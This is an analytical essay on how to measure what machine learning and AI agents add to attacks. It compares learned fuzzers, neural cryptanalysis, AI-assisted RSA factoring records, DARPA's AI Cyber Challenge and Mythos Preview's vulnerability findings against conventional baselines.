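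Nicolae and colleagues give three main reasons why earlier results looked so much better. One is that the earlier papers left out recent competitors. This criticism applies to NEUZZ's successors, MTFuzz and PreFuzz, more than to NEUZZ itself, which came out before AFL++.

They also argue that earlier comparisons ran fuzzers in slow configurations. A fuzzer can start a fresh copy of the program for every input, or it can use *persistent mode*, in which one copy handles many inputs in a row. Persistent mode is usually much faster. A slow configuration makes the time spent choosing inputs less noticeable, just as a slow hash function does for the time spent generating password guesses. Suppose a simple fuzzer needs 0.01 milliseconds to choose an input and a learned one needs 0.1. If the program takes 1 millisecond to run, the learned fuzzer tests only 8% fewer inputs in the same time. If the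 program takes 0.1 milliseconds, the learned fuzzer tests 45% fewer.

The third reason is that the network learned only trivial coverage, meaning edges that are easy to predict and therefore give the fuzzer little guidance. She and colleagues reported that their network was about 95% accurate. But if 95% of the entries in the data were "not reached", a network that always predicted "not reached" would be just as accurate but useless. They partly guarded against this by dropping edges that no training input reached and merging edges that always occurred together.

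Nicolae and colleagues measured this on Neuzz++, their own reimplementation of the method, so the result is only indirect evidence about the original, NEUZZ. It is in some tension with Wu and colleagues' finding that following the network's guidance worked better than doing the opposite, but both can be true if the network learned a little, though much less than its accuracy suggested. Neuzz++ improved on NEUZZ, but conventional fuzzers still beat it on almost every program.

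### The rebuttal

Five of NEUZZ's six inventors replied the following year. She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, call the re-test's main conclusion "entirely wrong" and blame four faults:

- an initialisation bug in persistent mode
- a program crash
- an error in collecting the network's training data
- a mistake in collecting the results

They add that the training data was noisy and that Nicolae and colleagues had not cleaned it properly. After correcting these problems, they found that NEUZZ outperformed AFL on four programs, with five runs each. They call these results preliminary.

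| Test | Programs | Runs per program | NEUZZ compared with AFL | AFL++ included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She and colleagues, 2018 | 10 | not stated | 2.7 times as many new edges | no |
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 | 28 | 5 | 10.5% more new edges, ahead on 19 programs | no |
| Nicolae and colleagues, 2023 | 23 | 30 | behind on 20 programs | yes |
| She and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | 5 | ahead on all 4 | no |

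The re-test was by far the largest of these studies, and its result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If AFL and NEUZZ were equally good, AFL would win on at least 20 of 23 programs in only about one in 4,000 tests. But a bug in the set-up can affect every run in the same way, and repeating the run thirty times doesn't correct for that. If the four faults are real, the 20 losses were those of a broken copy of NEUZZ. NEUZZ's inventors have an interest in finding such faults, but Nicolae and colleagues published their code, so anyone can check whether the faults are there.

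The rebuttal makes it plausible again that NEUZZ beats AFL, which fits Wu and colleagues' results, but it doesn't establish by how much or how generally. It covers only four programs, and performance varies widely from one program to the next. It also reports neither the spread between runs nor a significance test.

It also doesn't compare NEUZZ with AFL++, which is the more important gap for anyone estimating uplift. In 2018, AFL was a reasonable stand-in for what an attacker already had, so beating it would have been real uplift. By 2023, the same attacker could download AFL++ for free. A bug in the NEUZZ set-up gives no reason to doubt how well AFL++ performed. Nobody has shown whether NEUZZ, with the corrected code, beats AFL++ or loses to it.

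Nicolae and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and there seems to have been no independent re-run since. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, still repeats the original claim of NEUZZ's "substantial improvements" over AFL, and gives the number of real programs as twelve instead of ten. The baseline, AFL++, has also been updated since the re-test, which used version 3.15a. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used version 5.01a.

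Some newer work does start from the stronger baseline, AFL++. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) introduced MuoFuzz, which learns which kinds of change to an input work well after one another. It uses estimated probabilities rather than a neural network. MuoFuzz reached the most code on 10 of 13 programs and found four bugs that AFL++ missed, although AFL++ may also have found bugs that MuoFuzz missed. Other work, such as *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025), combines AFL++ with language models. The MuoFuzz result suggests that learning can improve on a strong fuzzer, which is more relevant to uplift today than any lead over AFL.

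### A checklist for a fair comparison

Most of these problems are common. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers, tried to reproduce claims from eight, and could not fully confirm the claims of any. Arp and colleagues found at least three of their ten pitfalls in every one of 30 leading papers on machine learning in security. Research on language models also has such problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers and found that the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

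Six questions cover the main points of the NEUZZ dispute.

1. **Does the test include the strongest current competitor?** Schloegel and colleagues found that 20% of papers left out at least one relevant leading fuzzer, and 3% even left out the tool on which they had built their own. Arp and colleagues recommend including simple models and methods without any learning. In one of their case studies, a simple linear classifier beat a neural network at spotting vulnerable code.

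2. **Did the tools run in the same mode, on equal hardware?** Eight of the 150 papers divided computing resources unfairly. In four of these, the new tool had extra time for preparation that did not count towards its limit. Learned fuzzers also raise the question of graphics cards, which AFL does not use. NEUZZ's network took under two minutes to train on one and up to 20 minutes without it, and NEUZZ retrains repeatedly. A fair test could give both sides the same amount of money to spend on hardware.

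3. **What happens without the learned part?** A researcher can replace the network's advice with random choices and leave everything else alone. If the tool does nearly as well, its advantage comes from ordinary engineering, which a conventional tool could copy. Wu and colleagues' reversed version comes close to this test. She and colleagues replaced their network with a linear model, which found 96% as many new edges on one program but only 36% as many on another. That shows what the more complex model added, but the linear model was also learned, so it cannot show what learning added.

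4. **Are there enough runs to rule out chance?** Two runs of the same fuzzer can differ a lot. With three runs each, a standard rank-based test (the Mann-Whitney test) can never reach significance at the 5% level, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. With five runs each, a clean sweep gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.008, but any overlap weakens it quickly. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten. They found that 63% of papers used no statistical test at all.

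5. **Did the researchers count results in the same way for every tool?** Of the 150 papers, 45% did not clearly explain how they measured coverage. Crash counts can mislead even more, because one bug can cause many crashes that look different. When Schloegel and colleagues re-tested a fuzzer called MemLock on three programs, it reported far more "unique" crashes than AFL. These came from only three bugs, while AFL had found four.

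6. **Did the re-testers contact the original authors?** According to She and colleagues, Nicolae and colleagues never contacted them. Inventors know how their tool should behave and may recognise a faulty installation at once. Schloegel and colleagues wrote to the authors of all eight papers that they tried to reproduce, and five groups answered. They published the authors' statements alongside their own results where the authors wished. Contact need not give the inventors a veto, and it could have exposed a bug in the NEUZZ set-up before the re-test spent 11 years of processor time.

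## Separating what the model contributed in code-breaking

Some of NEUZZ's lead over AFL came from ordinary engineering rather than from its neural network. When an AI system helps to break a code, it is similarly important to separate whether it supplied a new method or reduced the work needed to use a known one. The distinction matters for forecasting because defenders can usually counter such a reduction by using longer keys, but a new method can make a whole family of codes unsafe.

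A simple formula helps to separate the two:

cost of an attack = number of operations × cost per operation

A new method reduces the number of operations needed, often by a factor that grows with the length of the key. Faster hardware and better programming mostly reduce the time each operation takes.

### Neural networks against a weakened cipher

Speck is a cipher designed by the US National Security Agency. It scrambles a short block of data by repeating a simple step, called a round, with a secret key. The smallest version has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

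One standard approach is *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts two texts that differ in a chosen way and compares the scrambled outputs, or *ciphertexts*. After a few rounds of encryption, some differences between the ciphertexts are much more common than others, but each further round makes this pattern fainter.

*A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to tell whether a pair of ciphertexts came from plaintexts with a chosen difference or was random. Guessing would be right half the time. Gohr compared the network with the conventional method, a table of how likely each ciphertext difference is, which he computed in full.

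| Rounds of Speck (of 22) | Conventional table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

These accuracies are for a single pair, but an attacker can combine many pairs. With a simple majority vote at seven rounds, the network would need about 50 pairs to be right 95% of the time, and the table about 80.

Gohr also built an attack that recovers the key from 11 rounds with about as much work as 2<sup>38</sup> encryptions. The best earlier attack using a similar amount of data needed 2<sup>46</sup>, about 256 times as much. The network accounts for only part of this reduction, because Gohr also devised a more selective way of choosing which keys to try, and a conventional attack could have used something similar.

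The network never threatened the full cipher, because its accuracy fell from 93% to barely better than chance when three rounds were added, and an attack can reach only a few rounds further than the pattern it relies on. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023) credits Gohr with practical attacks on 11 and 12 rounds. Conventional attacks had already reached 14 rounds, but they required almost as much computation as trying every key.

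### Rebuilding what the network had learned

Benamira and colleagues (2021) worked out where the network's advantage came from. The conventional table uses only the difference between the two ciphertexts, while the network received both ciphertexts in full. They found that it had learned a good approximation of the table and also picked up information about the differences one and two rounds earlier. They then used conventional cryptanalysis to build a distinguisher that used the same information without a neural network, and it was about as accurate as Gohr's.

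The uplift therefore depends on the date of the baseline. The network improved on the methods cryptanalysts had in 2019, but it had almost no advantage over the conventional method of 2021. Nobody had built that conventional method until the network's results showed that there was something to find. Machine learning therefore contributed a discovery, even though an attacker no longer needs the network to use it.

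Later work has extended the approach to other ciphers and other kinds of attack. The Simeck study reported the first practical attacks on 16 and 17 rounds of Simeck, a cipher related to Speck. It also calculated a full conventional table for the cipher, and its networks were more accurate than the table at nine and ten rounds. The table is a careful baseline, but like Gohr's, it leaves out the extra information that Benamira and colleagues had identified. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the networks found anything that a modern conventional method would miss.

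Some of the reported progress also comes from giving the network more data. Several papers gave their network a group of ciphertext pairs at once, and its accuracy rose, but extra pairs raise accuracy even when the network is no better, as the majority vote shows. In *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers*, Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022) combined single-pair scores properly and found that the claimed gains from using groups were marginal at best.

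### Learning with errors

Attacks on *learning with errors* (LWE) tested machine learning on a problem of more practical importance. LWE underlies much of *post-quantum* encryption, which should remain secure against future quantum computers. One such encryption standard, ML-KEM (formerly Kyber), already protects web browsers and messaging services such as Signal and iMessage (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

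In LWE, the attacker sees many examples of the form

*b* = **a** · **s** + *e* (mod *q*)

where **a** is a random list of numbers, **s** is a secret list of the same length, *e* is a small random error and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. The aim is to find **s**. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough.

In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict *b* from **a**. A network that can do this must have learned something about the secret, and the researchers then extracted the secret from it. According to the follow-up *SALSA PICANTE* (2023), the first secrets recovered this way had at most 128 entries, of which at most four were 1 and the rest 0. There are only about 11 million such secrets, so a program could quickly try them all. The result showed that the idea could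 work, but gave no uplift over exhaustive search.

Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) ran a much harder test in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, comparing four attacks on problems with realistic dimensions but artificially sparse secrets, in which nearly every entry is zero. These are the results for the dimensions of the smallest version of Kyber, whose secrets have 512 entries.

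| Attack | Main technique | Nonzero entries in the secret | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA | Lattice reduction, then a neural network | 9 | 28–36 hours |
| Cool & Cruel | Lattice reduction, then statistics | 11 | 28–36 hours |
| uSVP | Lattice reduction alone | none recovered | over 1,100 hours |
| Dual hybrid | Lattice reduction and guessing | up to 4, without finding the secret | under 1 hour |

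*Lattice reduction* is a conventional technique that turns LWE examples into ones that are easier to work with. The dual hybrid attack solved an easier problem than the other attacks, since it only distinguished LWE examples from random numbers.

SALSA clearly beat uSVP, but uSVP is a weak baseline for sparse secrets because it makes no special use of sparseness. Cool & Cruel is a stronger baseline, and it did slightly better than SALSA without using a neural network. Both attacks begin with lattice reduction, which SALSA uses to turn a few thousand examples into about two million for training. Comparing them is therefore close to testing SALSA with its learned part replaced, and the neural network added nothing that statistics could not. Overlapping groups of researchers developed the two attacks and ran the benchmark, so this was not a comparison in which sceptics chose a rival that suited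 their case.

Neither attack threatens real keys. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, about 350 of the secret's 512 entries are nonzero on average, compared with the 11 that Cool & Cruel could handle.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

In September 2026, AI agents helped set two code-breaking records with a decades-old method. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with that number. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and researchers still use them to measure progress in factoring.

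A team of academics set the previous factoring record, 829 bits, in 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of the 862-bit number RSA-260 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). He had used Cognition's agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic followed on September 19 with an 896-bit number that he says he "factored with Claude" (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics cards and ran it on idle machines, according to Ivezic (2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

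| Number | Bits | Year | Difficulty (RSA-250 = 1) | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 1 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2026 | 2.6 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 2026 | 6.7 | 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is one graphics card running for a year. The 2020 figure comes from Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, and the one for RSA-896 from Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The difficulty column uses the standard approximation for the *number field sieve*, the best known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. For a number *N*, the work grows roughly as

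exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup>)

The **algorithm** was the number field sieve, which the 2020 team had also used, with a free program called CADO-NFS. Rumours in November 2026 that AI had found a much faster way to factor seem to have started with six AI-written papers from Google. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that the papers prove the existing sieve's running time without relying on unproven assumptions. That is new mathematics, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for factoring.

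The **hardware** made a large difference. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250. That would be about 8,100 core-years, so each graphics card did the work of about 600 of the older cores. The saving in money is much smaller. Lu estimated the computing cost at about $400,000 at market prices. At an assumed price of two cents per core-hour, the conventional run would cost about $1.4 million, 3.5 times as much.

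Access to hardware also explains most of the step from the first record to the second. RSA-896 is about 2.6 times as hard to factor as RSA-260, and Weis used 2.2 times as many GPU-years on it. Eisele reports that the run took ten days, which implies about 1,100 GPUs running at once, more than most attackers have to spare.

The agents mainly contributed engineering, by rewriting complex software for a different kind of chip. Even this idea was not new, since *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* (2014) had already reported running one step of the sieve on a graphics card. The agents may have saved specialists months of work, or made it worthwhile to do a project that no specialist would have bothered with. The prizes for factoring these numbers ended long ago, and Thomé called RSA-260 "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit".

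Human direction is the hardest part to assess from outside. Lu and Weis chose the targets and had access to the machines, and someone else using the same agent might have made no progress. Early accounts of who did what can also be wrong. After Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", Scientific American first reported that Lu had apparently used no AI.

The timing of the records doesn't show how much the AI contributed either. The record rose from 768 bits in December 2009 to 829 in February 2020, or about six bits a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 868 bits by September 2026. The Devin record was roughly on trend, and the Claude record was nearly five years ahead of the trend. A trend based on two points is weak, but it is a better baseline than assuming the record would have stayed at 829 bits without AI.

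### Measuring the AI's share

A fair test would give several teams the same software, graphics cards and deadline, but give agents to only some of them. The teams without agents should get the money that the others spend on tokens. Each team could run its finished program on smaller numbers that take hours to factor, without having to set another record. The researchers could then compare the cost per number and the working time that went into each program.

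The results might look like these invented figures:

| Program | Preparation | Cost per test number |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program on ordinary processors | none | $1,400 |
| Adapted to graphics cards by experts | 90 days | $450 |
| Adapted by experts with agents | 10 days | $400 |
| Adapted by non-specialists with agents | 15 days | $500 |

Moving to graphics cards saves $950 per number without any AI. Agents save the experts only another $50 per number, but also shorten preparation by 80 days. If non-specialists could not have adapted the program on their own, agents save them $900 per number. Comparing the first row with the third, which is roughly the comparison possible with the 2026 records, would attribute the whole $1,000 saving to AI.

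### When AI does find a new method

Other results from 2026 did involve new methods. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was evaluating. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that two years of expert review had missed. This reduced the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>.

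That is a 67-million-fold reduction in computation on any hardware, so faster chips cannot account for it. The human baseline is also unusually good because experts had been trying to break the same scheme. However, nobody knows how much time those experts spent or what they would have found with another $100,000 (roughly what Anthropic's computing cost), so this isn't an equal-budget comparison. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme. The immediate gain to attackers was small because HAWK was still a candidate.

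Some savings are hard to categorize. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make these attacks cheaper. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, says computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5. Even if the technique is new, a saving of that size has about the same effect as cheaper hardware. Keys of 2048 bits or more, the current standard, remain secure.

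A new method can also be of no use to attackers for now. Also in November, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on the kind of mathematical structure used in ML-KEM. For very large problems, it needs far fewer operations than earlier attacks. But this advantage appears as one dimension of the problem grows, and ML-KEM fixes that dimension at 256. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers estimated that using it to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. The best earlier attacks would need far fewer operations, but they are still far out of reach.

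The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make real keys easier to break. It also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic reported that it found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. Reports of such failures are needed to estimate how often AI finds new methods, because a list of successes does not show how many attempts were made.

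## Comparing language models with conventional bug-finding tools

Attackers rarely need to break a cipher, because ordinary software contains plenty of bugs. Fuzzers and *code scanners* are two kinds of conventional tool for finding them. A fuzzer provides an input that triggers each bug it finds, but it misses bugs in code that its inputs never reach. A code scanner searches the source code for patterns that often indicate a mistake. It doesn't run the code, so it can examine parts that a fuzzer doesn't reach, but many of its warnings are false.

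A language model can combine the two approaches by reading the code, working out what input would reach a suspicious line, and running the program to check. The uplift is the number of bugs it finds that the older tools would have missed at the same cost.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, and its authors include organisers and members of three finalist teams.

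The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in open-source programs written in C and Java. They wrote most of these specially so that the models could not have memorised them. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the system received a recent change to the code and had to determine whether it had introduced a bug. In the other 16, it had to search the whole program. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

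The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. They already had test programs that feed inputs to particular parts of the code. A discovery counted only if the system submitted an input that triggered the bug. This rule kept out false alarms, but it also excluded any bug the test programs could not reach.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. The winning team alone found 43, the same number that all the teams together patched. DARPA first gave the number planted as 70 and later corrected it. The systems also found real, unplanted bugs. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

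In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Carney put the seven teams' total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That total excludes two years of development. DARPA's average of about $152 per task makes bug-finding sound cheaper than it was. At that price, $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 tasks, so the average must count every successful discovery, patch and report by every team, including repeats. The teams spent about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct vulnerabilities, although that also paid for the patches and for seven teams to search the same code.

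The winner, Team Atlanta, published each team's results and spending in its report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The report's vulnerability counts predate DARPA's correction.

| Team | Vulnerabilities found | Spent on language models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
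| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | $700 | $7,800 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many vulnerabilities as the winner while spending about 1/27 as much on language models. Its system relied on fuzzing and used language models only for supporting tasks, such as writing starting inputs. The final ranking is a poor measure of bug-finding ability because patches earned far more points than discoveries. 42-b3yond-6ug finished sixth after a software fault cost it most of its patch points.

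However, the table doesn't show that models were useless. Trail of Bits and Theori, which both relied more on models, largely stopped scoring partway through, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the two teams' systems ran out of disk space on one very large program.

### What ordinary fuzzing would have found

The competition had no conventional entrant to serve as a baseline, so Zhang and colleagues ran one afterwards. They fuzzed each test program that could reach a planted vulnerability for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, and combined the results of three runs. Their figures, together with DARPA's, give this breakdown:

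| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzing found it | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Fuzzing missed it, but at least one team found it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Planted | 40 | 23 | 63 |

Fuzzing, which uses no language model, thus found 34 of the planted vulnerabilities, more than half. All seven teams missed two of those 34. The uplift from language models is likely in the 22 vulnerabilities that fuzzing missed, most of which were in Java programs.

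The fuzzing also cost little, taking 8,906 core-hours, or about $450 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. A real user would not know which test programs could reach a bug, but fuzzing all of them in the same way for every challenge would have cost about $11,000, still far less than most teams spent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fuzzing or a different fuzzer might have found more, so the teams' lead of 22 might have been smaller with equal budgets.

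They attribute most of that lead to language models. They did not test this by removing the models from the systems, but their argument is reasonable. Three of the teams had added little to basic fuzzing except language models, and all three found several vulnerabilities that fuzzing missed. The bugs also fit this explanation, since many required an input in a strict format or one that the program would first decompress or decode. Random changes nearly always break such an input, whereas a model can read the code that checks the format and write an input that passes.

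The models also often had a strong hint. Of the 22 vulnerabilities, 15 were in challenges that showed the system a recent code change. This task is realistic, since attackers and defenders can both watch for changes to open-source software, but it is much easier than searching millions of lines of code.

There is less evidence on code scanners, because Zhang and colleagues did not run one as a baseline. The closest comparison was a side task in which the systems judged whether 13 scanner-style reports were genuine. Eight were. The two teams with reported results for all 13 got ten and nine right, while calling every report genuine would have got eight right.

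### Which component found the bug?

Kim and colleagues also broke down the winning system's results by component. In the final, it produced 118 inputs that passed an automatic check, 84 of which came from its main discovery component, Atlantis-Multilang. Some of the 118 triggered the same vulnerability, which is why the number is much larger than 43.

| Part of Atlantis-Multilang | Use of language models | Verified findings | Share of all 118 |
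|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied starting inputs (seeds) | none | 9 | 7.6% |
| Supplied fuzzer | none | 58 | 49.2% |
| Fuzzer with a constraint solver | only during development | 2 | 1.7% |
| Dictionaries of useful strings | low | 0 | 0% |
| Descriptions of the input format | medium | 8 | 6.8% |
| MLLA, a group of model-driven agents | high | 7 | 5.9% |

The supplied seeds and fuzzer account for 56.8% of the whole system's verified findings, and MLLA, the most model-driven module, accounts for 5.9%. They account for 80% and 8%, respectively, of Atlantis-Multilang's own 84 findings. Kim and colleagues conclude that solid conventional engineering has to come before language models.

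But this method credits a finding to whichever tool produced the final input, and the tools were sharing their inputs. Suppose a model writes a file that gets past a program's format checks but causes no crash. The fuzzer then changes one byte of the file, and the program crashes. The fuzzer gets all the credit, although it might never have got past the checks alone. Kim and colleagues say they saw this in practice, with each module reaching new code that helped the others, including the supplied fuzzer. A fuzzer's results can also help a model by showing it where to look.

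A better measure of a component's contribution is what the system loses without it:

contribution = findings of the full system − findings without the component

In an invented example, a fuzzer and a model together find 20 bugs. The fuzzer produced the final input for 15 of them and the model for 5. The fuzzer alone finds 9 bugs and the model alone finds 6. Removing the model therefore misses 11 bugs, more than twice the 5 for which it produced the final input, and removing the fuzzer misses 14. These losses add up to more than 20 because some bugs are found only when both tools are used. One way to divide the total is the *Shapley value*, which averages what each tool adds when it comes first and when it comes second. It gives the fuzzer 11.5 bugs and the model 8.5.

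Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how large the error can be in practice. Their paper, *FuzzingBrain V2*, describes a successor to the system that came fourth in the final. The successor has a background fuzzer that explores the whole program and a second fuzzer that concentrates on code a language model flags as suspicious. They tested it on the 40 planted C vulnerabilities, then removed each fuzzer in turn.

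| Component | Credited with the final input | Lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background fuzzer | 21 of 36 | 1 |
| Model-guided fuzzer | 15 of 36 | 17 |

The background fuzzer gets credit for most of the findings, but the system can find nearly all of them without it, though more slowly. The same may not be true of Team Atlanta's system, which worked differently, but the result still makes MLLA's 5.9% weak evidence that language models contributed little.

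### A re-run on 40 of the challenges

FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of those 40 vulnerabilities, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta, the 2025 champion, and 26 for Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The conditions were far from equal. Sheng and colleagues apparently took Team Atlanta's figure from the competition instead of running its system again. The table also includes results from the ordinary fuzzing that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same 40 vulnerabilities.

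| | FuzzingBrain V2 | Ordinary fuzzing | Team Atlanta | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of 40 | 36 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | none | o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Told which test program to use | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Human guidance | none | none | none | up to 2 hours per challenge |
| Time limit | 2 or 4 hours | 6 hours, three runs | 6 or 12 hours | 2 hours |
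| Spending limit per challenge | $150 or $400 | computing only | share of a $135,000 budget | not stated |

Being told which test program to use is a big advantage. Wireshark, the program with the most planted vulnerabilities, had 47 test programs. Team Atlanta's system had to cover all of them while handling up to eight challenges at once and writing patches. It used models from 2025. The gap between 36 and 29 therefore reflects better models, a better system and an easier task.

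The comparison also leaves out conventional tools, even though ordinary fuzzing beat two of the three AI systems. FuzzingBrain V2 found six more of the 40 vulnerabilities than fuzzing that also had the right test program. It spent only $1,786 on all 40 challenges, or about $50 for each vulnerability it found, but fuzzing with the right test program costs about $5 per run at the price assumed above.

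Prior exposure to the challenges is another problem. DARPA planned to release them by October 2025, and Sheng and colleagues do not report checking whether the models had seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues avoided this risk in their tests of patching by using a model whose training data ended in October 2024. The developers' exposure may matter more. They had competed in the final with a system that found only 14 of the 40, and they built the new system afterwards, so they may have designed it around challenges that they knew the first had failed.

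FuzzingBrain V2 still made some progress. It found two C vulnerabilities that both ordinary fuzzing and all seven teams in 2025 had missed because the input had to pass through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling. It found one of them by reading the encryption scheme in the source code and reproducing it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Previously unknown bugs avoid the problem of exposure, since no model can have memorised them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, the model that later found the weakness in HAWK, had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

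*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the bugs. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

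Another bug had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. It is Carlini and colleagues' best example of a bug that fuzzers had missed, because FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. The bug appears only when a video frame has vastly more parts than any normal frame, which a fuzzer's random changes would almost never produce. It was not critical, and they think it would be hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found other vulnerabilities.

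Years of fuzzing, on a budget far larger than $10,000, are a demanding baseline. But the comparison favors the model, because fuzzers had already found the bugs they are good at finding, and developers had fixed them. Almost any different method will find some of the bugs that remain. The FFmpeg result shows only that the model can find bugs that fuzzing missed. Testing whether it could replace fuzzing would require running both methods on the same new code.

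### How many findings were real?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22. By then, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
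| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Valid vulnerabilities | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the checked findings were valid, a very good rate by the standards of code scanners, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic expects this set to yield nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, assuming that the unchecked findings are as good as the checked ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true figure will be lower. Separately, about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software.

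Software maintainers rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings almost five months after the launch. Among the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported closer agreement between the model and contractors hired by Anthropic, who gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers know better how people use their software, but they may also have reasons to play down its flaws.

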